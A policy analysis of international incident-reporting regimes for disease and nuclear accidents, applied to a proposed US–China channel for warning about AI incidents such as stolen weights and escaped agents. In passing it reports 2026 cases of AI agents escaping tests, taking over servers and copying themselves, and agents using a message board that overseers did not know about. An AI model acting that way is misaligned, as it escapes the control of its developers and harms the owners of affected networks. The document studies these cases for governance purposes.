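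On 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known case of SARS, China reported 300 cases and five deaths and said that the outbreak was under control. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the disease eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*). WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

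The health rules in force at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not have to report a new disease. WHO also lacked the authority to tell other countries what it had learned about an outbreak unless the affected country confirmed it.

The International Health Regulations (2005), which took effect in June 2007, changed both rules. A government must assess whether an unusual outbreak is serious, is unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including SARS, are always reportable. The 24 hours start once the government has assessed the outbreak, so a government that takes two weeks to do so hasn't missed the deadline.

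WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. It must first ask the country concerned about them, and the country has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. If the country refuses WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak and the risk is large enough, WHO can tell other governments what it knows.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan health officials about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked China to verify it on 1 January 2020, and on 3 January Chinese officials sent information about 44 cases. The reply took about two days instead of one. WHO published its first notice on 5 January in its Disease Outbreak News, which *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* calls WHO's only official public record of outbreaks.

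China confirmed the COVID-19 outbreak three days after the first outside report, compared with 76 days for SARS. But other countries waited longer for the facts they needed most. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, several days after laboratories had worked it out. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

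The regulations require a country to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information after its first report, but set no deadline for any particular fact. An agreement on AI incidents should therefore set a second deadline for the facts the receiving country most needs, such as whether the model can copy itself and which other machines it has contacted.

In June 2024, WHO's members amended the regulations. The amended text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), keeps the 24-hour rule but changes "may" to "should" in two places. A country that has too little information to know whether it must report an event should now keep WHO informed about it. If a country refuses WHO's help, WHO should now share what it knows with other governments when the risk justifies it.

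The amendments also create a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and require WHO to work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products during emergencies. They took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, had rejected them that July.

The amendments say "should", which is still weaker than "must", and they don't let WHO inspect a site without the government's consent. They would have given WHO a stronger reason to publish its doubts, but would not have forced China to confirm sooner that the disease was spreading between people.

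### How quickly countries report

Even governments that intend to report an outbreak often take more than a day to do so. In *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020) found that reports of 232 outbreaks reached WHO a median of three days after national authorities learned of them.

| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first case to detection | Median days from detection to telling WHO |
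|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Countries became much faster at finding outbreaks but slower to report them. The total still fell, because the improvement in detection was larger.

A newer study, *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), examined 83 African outbreaks in 2024 and found quicker reporting at an earlier step, from health facilities to national authorities. These reports arrived within a day 73.5% of the time, but facilities learned of only 39.8% of the outbreaks in under three days. The figures cover reporting within countries, so they don't show that governments now tell WHO any faster.

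McAlarnen and colleagues studied 318 outbreaks worldwide between 1996 and 2009 and found that reports became public sooner in countries with a freer press and more internet users. Their statistical model, which is based on factors such as these, predicts a delay of 13.3 days for China in 2003 and 5.7 days in 2009. They suggest that the new regulations and scrutiny after SARS may have shortened the delay. The model has no variable for either, so the predicted fall is poor evidence that the regulations changed China's behaviour.

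The study *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* provides better evidence that the treaty helped. It measures how far official WHO reports lagged behind ProMED-mail, an informal email service for disease experts. The gap narrowed after countries adopted the 2005 regulations, but it had already narrowed sharply in 2003, which the paper lists as a possible source of distortion in the result.

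Governments may also be slow to report because they don't want to. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) used data from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness contributed to delays, as did a lack of staff and laboratories. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political and bureaucratic obstacles to getting a report even as far as the national government. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board similarly didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents.

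### What made governments likelier to report

Outside detection made a large difference in several of these cases, but it did not always produce a full answer.

| Event | First outside report | Government's first confirmation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 28 April 1986 | 28 April | Hours |
| SARS | 27 November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | 76 days |
| Ruthenium-106 | 2 October 2017 | 21 November, of the readings only | 50 days; no country has declared an accident |
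| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 3 January 2020 | 3 days |

In the SARS case, WHO had an early report but could not publish it. The ruthenium measurements became public and suggested a source in one region, but Russia didn't admit to an accident, perhaps because the cloud was harmless and other governments had little reason to press Russia.

A neutral body helps most when it can publish what it knows. Ge compared countries' outbreak reports before and after WHO gained that power. Reports increased from countries that were politically distant from the United States and its allies. These countries could expect strict travel bans and little help if they reported an outbreak, but they gained less by hiding one once WHO could reveal it anyway. But Ge counts the notices that WHO published, so part of the increase may reflect WHO's decisions about what to publish.

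Both help and punishment affected how African countries reported meningitis. After a large outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. In 1996, WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports from 54 countries.

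Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about five percentage points more each year than before. Once vaccine was available, the share rose by about six points more each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change. The fall was largest outside the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are less common and a government could more easily claim to have none.

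The evidence that help encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that punishment discourages it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues compared meningitis with measles directly, the increase in reporting remained clear, but the earlier fall became only weakly significant. WHO also introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis at about the same time as the vaccine supply, which may explain some of the increase. For AI, the most useful help would probably be to offer engineers, only to governments that report, who could identify the model and find other copies.

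Countries that report quickly can suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations are meant to prevent unnecessary restrictions but provide no strong means of stopping them.

Companies and the public also cause these losses. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* found that government decisions only partly explained why travel stopped during the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic, and that pressure from the media, the public and the travel industry also contributed. Similarly, A could promise not to punish C for reporting a stolen model, but it couldn't stop foreign customers from leaving C's data centres. Keeping the warning confidential at first would reduce that loss, provided the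 governments concerned received it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ruthenium-106 drifted across borders, and scientists measured it at about 330 places. Its chemistry helped them work out what kind of plant had released it. A stolen model running quietly in country C produces nothing that another country's sensors can detect, so outside detection, which did much to end the silence over Chernobyl, will be far weaker for AI.

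The treaties also place the main duty on the country where the event happens, because that country usually knows first. After a theft of weights, however, A has the information about the copy running in C. A less prominent rule in the health regulations fits this case better. It requires countries, as far as practicable, to tell WHO within 24 hours of finding evidence of a health risk outside their territory, as shown by imported or exported cases. An equivalent rule for AI would require A to report a copy in C even though nothing dangerous was happening in A.

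Hidden copies of an AI model make it harder to know when the emergency is over. Radiation decays, and an outbreak ends when there are no new cases for long enough, but someone can keep a model's weights on a drive for years and then run the model again.

A warning about stolen weights can help a rival government find them, whereas news of a reactor accident doesn't give a neighbour a working reactor. Virus samples are a partial precedent because they can be used to develop vaccines. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in return for sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. A developer whose weights are abroad has more to lose, including its lead over competitors, and may press its government to stay silent.

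Because AI models have military value, governments would press for an exemption like the one for nuclear weapons. The Nyonoksa accident shows the danger of a broad exemption, since a government can claim it and outsiders may not be able to check whether it applies. An AI agreement could let governments keep secret what a military model does and how it got out, but require them to give the address of any foreign machine it has reached.

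## Whether the United States and China would warn each other

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By late November, they had not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer a message, or how soon. Whether either government would send a warning depends heavily on the case, because each has good reasons to report an agent that escaped from a private company but almost none to report a model that its own spies stole.

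### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice-Premier He Lifeng's delegation in New York on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) gives Bessent's more optimistic account, in which the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. One aim was a shared view of major risks such as out-of-control agents. The Chinese side was more reserved, and a short Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions the talks but no hotline.

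The two governments settled the matter within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published its fact sheet on 25 September, and China published its list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

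| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

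"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but China's text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general. It could matter if American officials later decided that only very capable models can cause an "SI incident", because a worm running on a small published model might then not count.

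A bigger problem is that both texts commit their parties to a communication channel but not to giving a warning, so a phone line that nobody ever used would satisfy either text. The 1986 nuclear convention, by contrast, requires a country to notify others.

### What was still missing in mid-November

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. His statement goes further than the September texts because it mentions alerts, but he was speaking only for the United States.

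A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The September texts set no deadlines either. EconoTimes also reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Read literally, this covers an American agent that escapes into a Chinese network but not a stolen American model that Chinese officials find in Chengdu.

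Chinese commentary identified much the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the two sides needed to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for them to decide what to do about a government that fails to report, which none of the American statements proposed. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two sides had left specific issues for November because time was very short in September.

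Staffing may be hard to settle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on frontier AI, including the Treasury, the State Department, CISA and the National Security Agency, but finds that none is clearly responsible for reducing risks with China. It describes a similar problem in China, where the work is spread across at least eight bodies, from the internet regulator to the armed forces.

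Bessent and He are senior enough to agree on a channel, but their trade negotiators are the wrong people to trace a server at night. The simplest solution would be for the two national response teams, CISA and CNCERT, to staff the channel. Each could call a named senior official when a message needed a political decision.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

Trump and Xi certainly discussed AI in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is much less clear whether officials held the promised dialogue.

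Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It says the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but doesn't mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safeguards, but BigGo is a news aggregator and Xinhua's account doesn't use that phrase.

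Bessent described the most specific result on 20 November, when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule would be useful, but it would not have applied to any of the 2026 escapes, which happened in companies and in a British government institute's tests.

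A 24 November commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials therefore seem either not to have held a separate session by then or not to have announced one. They could have met in the last week of the month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

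The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Publicly known crises suggest that installing a line is easier than getting the two governments to use it.

| Year | What happened | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week |
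| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary |
| 2024 | China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific | China told the United States in advance |

The Pentagon requested the 2023 call on 4 February, immediately after a fighter destroyed the balloon, which the Pentagon said was for surveillance. China declined the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Chinese defence ministry had received the request, so better equipment would have made no difference. China had also cut several military contacts in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries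 agreed to restore them only in November 2023.

China's missile notice in 2024 shows that the same government will send a warning when silence would endanger itself, since an unannounced missile might look like an attack. These few cases can't show how often the lines work, because governments rarely publicise calls that went well and most public accounts of failed calls are American.

The 2015 cyber hotline is the closest precedent in subject matter. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each country should respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up regular talks between policing and security ministers, and a hotline for raising problems with those requests. The hotline was therefore more a way to complain about slow answers than to send a first warning. The talks lapsed after 2017, and there is little public evidence of how much either country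 used the hotline.

The two countries' first attempt to discuss AI risks also faded. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when they met American leaders near San Francisco in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four people who attended.

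That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described its results as very limited. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to chip controls. In *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the newsletter adds that diplomats from the department for North America led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical questions. That August, China indicated there would be a second round, but according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, direct contact on AI safety stopped for two years, until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

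The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation that works on crisis communications, argues for regular contact before a crisis. These calls would test the phone numbers and let the two duty officers learn each other's habits. If calls were routine, answering one would also not look like a political concession. This might have helped in 2001, when the Americans struggled to reach anyone. It would probably have helped less in 2023, when China's leaders chose not to talk, although they might be less tempted to cut a technical line between response teams than one between defence ministers.

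### When a government gains by disclosing

A small model helps to explain when either government would use the channel. Disclosing an incident costs a government D, which includes embarrassment, lost secrets and possible sanctions. It also brings help worth B. If the government hides the incident, its rival finds out with probability p, and being caught then costs H. The government does better by disclosing when:

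D − B < p × H

Suppose D is 10, B is 2 and H is 12. Disclosing then leaves the government 8 worse off overall, and hiding leaves it 12 × p worse off on average. The government should therefore disclose only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 8/12, or two thirds. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | D | B | H | Disclose if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
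| Starting example | 10 | 2 | 12 | 67% |
| Agent escapes from a private company | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% |
| Military system escapes, and nobody would take it for an attack | 20 | 2 | 15 | Never |
| Military system escapes, and it looks like an attack | 20 | 2 | 60 | 30% |
| Stolen weights that the government wants to keep | 30 | 0 | 20 | Never |
| The same weights, after the government loses control of them | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25% |

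"Never" means that disclosure would hurt the government more than getting caught, so it would hide the incident even if discovery were certain. The two military rows differ only in H. A government has far more to lose if its rival mistakes an accident for an attack, which is why in 1971 the superpowers could accept a duty to report nuclear weapons accidents.

In the starting example, the best way to encourage disclosure is to make it less damaging to the discloser. Halving D lowers the threshold from 67% to 25%, while doubling H or tripling B lowers it only to 33%. The two governments could reduce D by keeping first messages confidential and promising not to use them as grounds for sanctions.

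To encourage reporting, a penalty has to apply only to concealment. If the United States instead imposed a penalty of 6 on China for any escaped agent, whether or not China reported it, both D and H would rise by 6. The threshold would rise to 14/18, or 78%, so China would be less likely to report.

The chance of being caught also depends on how long the rival can keep looking. If the rival has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident each week, its chance is 34% over four weeks and 69% over 11 weeks. In the starting example, a government would hide the incident if it expected the rival's logs to disappear after a month, but disclose it if it expected them to last three months. Keeping server logs for longer, and telling the other side, is therefore a cheap way to encourage honesty.

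The 2026 escapes suggest that p may be low for small intrusions, since some victims noticed nothing and Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents it had found.

The model assumes that a government acts as one person and knows what has happened. In practice, the officials who would be blamed for an accident may be the ones deciding whether to report it, and they may care more about their own jobs than about H. The government may also wait a few days to see whether anyone notices, which the formula doesn't allow for. If the government learns of only half of all incidents and discloses 80% of those, it reports 40% of the total.

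### One's own model loose in the rival's territory

A warning is most likely when one country could mistake an escaped agent for an attack by the other's government. Suppose an agent escapes from a company in California and takes over a server at a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace its commands to the United States and may conclude that the US government is attacking them. A US message explaining that the agent escaped from a private test, and stating when the developer stopped it, would protect the United States as much as China.

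The escape may have revealed a weakness in China's network that American intelligence would like to keep using. Intelligence officers could argue against sending the technical details, though they would have less reason to oppose a short message saying the intrusion was an accident.

The White House might also not know, because no American law requires a developer to tell the federal government about an escape like this. Chinese organisations have to report serious network incidents within hours. Beijing might therefore hear about a Chinese model's escape sooner than Washington would hear about an American one, provided the Chinese developer noticed it and regulators treated it as serious enough.

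If a criminal steals an American model and runs it in China, the United States has much more to lose by warning China, because the warning reveals where the weights are. The channel should therefore allow partial warnings that report the attack without mentioning the weights, since the United States may otherwise send no warning.

### The rival's model found at home

Suppose Chinese officials discover a stolen American model running quietly in Chengdu. They can shut it down without American help, so B is small. If they say nothing, they can keep a copy, and nobody in the United States is well placed to find out. With D at 15, B at 2 and H at 10, China would never disclose.

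That changes if the model is attacking Chinese hospitals or copying itself faster than hosts can remove it. The American developer knows what the model can do and how to recognise it, so B could become large enough for China to ask for help.

China would also have to worry that a warning might make it look guilty of theft. In April 2026, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Aaj TV's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology* (2026). Distillation doesn't involve copying the weights, but after that accusation, an American official who heard from China that an American model was running in Chengdu might first suspect the Chinese government of stealing it. An agreement could help by stating that reporting a model is not an admission of having stolen it.

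Theft of Chinese models is less common because many Chinese developers publish their weights. A rule about stolen weights would therefore mostly benefit the United States, so China may reasonably want something in return, such as prompt warnings about American agents that enter Chinese networks.

### A model that one's own services stole

If China's intelligence service stole the American model, warning the United States would mean giving up the model, or at least admitting to having it, and China would receive nothing it needed in return. The same is true if American spies stole an unpublished Chinese model. The victim also has reason to stay silent, because a message would reveal that it had discovered the theft and perhaps how. Neither side is likely to use the channel after a theft, however the agreement is drafted.

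The thief's incentives change if the stolen copy escapes from a government laboratory and starts damaging the thief's own networks. Help from the developer may then be worth the embarrassment, particularly if the thief can ask for it without explaining where the model came from. The first message should therefore require a description of the danger and the addresses of affected machines, and leave the model's history for later. This would let some thieves avoid blame for a while, but other countries need the addresses more urgently than an admission of theft.

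### A model loose in a third country

If an American or Chinese model is running without permission in Malaysia, the first warning should go to Malaysia, whose authorities can reach the machine. The US–China channel can't replace that warning, but it is useful as a second step because the model may next attack Chinese or American targets, or copy itself to a machine in either country.

China has a particular reason to hide such a case. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on an export blacklist. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia, telling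 Washington could reveal which company was using which chips.

China might tell Malaysia but not the United States, and Malaysia might keep quiet to protect its data centre business. A partial solution is to let the country where the data centre is located pass on the addresses the attack is coming from without naming the customer.

Washington and Beijing might each assume the other had warned Malaysia. Whichever government learns of the incident first should warn Malaysia, then use the channel to tell the other that it has.

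### What optimists and sceptics expect

Optimists think the two governments have a common interest despite their rivalry. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. He added that China worries the United States may not regulate its most advanced models enough. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important start.

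Some Chinese researchers would begin with the least divisive cases. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University sees the best opportunity in preventing misuse by non-state actors, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. This fits the incentive model well, since neither government loses much by reporting a criminal. A focus on misuse would leave out an agent that escapes with nobody directing it, although officials often won't know at first whether a person is involved.

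Unofficial talks have also covered definitions. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai where more than 30 participants from the two countries discussed grades of AI risk and what each side means by "loss of control". That should make it easier to agree on triggers, though the participants couldn't commit their governments to anything.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends sharing information regularly and keeping this separate from bargaining over export controls. The September proposal left out chip controls. But even if one government keeps the two subjects separate, the other can still connect them, as China did in Geneva.

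Asia Times reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing its lead, and would tighten its controls on China regardless. The United States did tighten them. Its offer of a channel could still have been sincere, because it could want both to slow China down and to avoid being blamed for an accident. But the tighter controls give China more to lose by revealing anything about its chips or models.

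American statements also support the sceptics. Bessent said in November that the United States needed to keep its lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a similar divide at the Shenzhen summit. But a duty to warn wouldn't slow any developer down, so Trump's objection to guardrails is a fairly weak reason to expect him to oppose such a duty.

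Abiri, writing in Caixin, raises a different objection, that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. He calls the channel a good first step but says the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Several of the 2026 escapes complicate his proposal because they happened during tests before release, when a warning may be the only protection another country has.

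The optimists have the better argument about escaped agents, and the sceptics have the better one about stolen weights. It is harder to say whether the channel would survive a serious quarrel, because earlier quarrels badly damaged contact between the two governments. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and duty officers on both sides still answered test calls the following week, that would be much better evidence for the optimists than anything the governments have announced so far.
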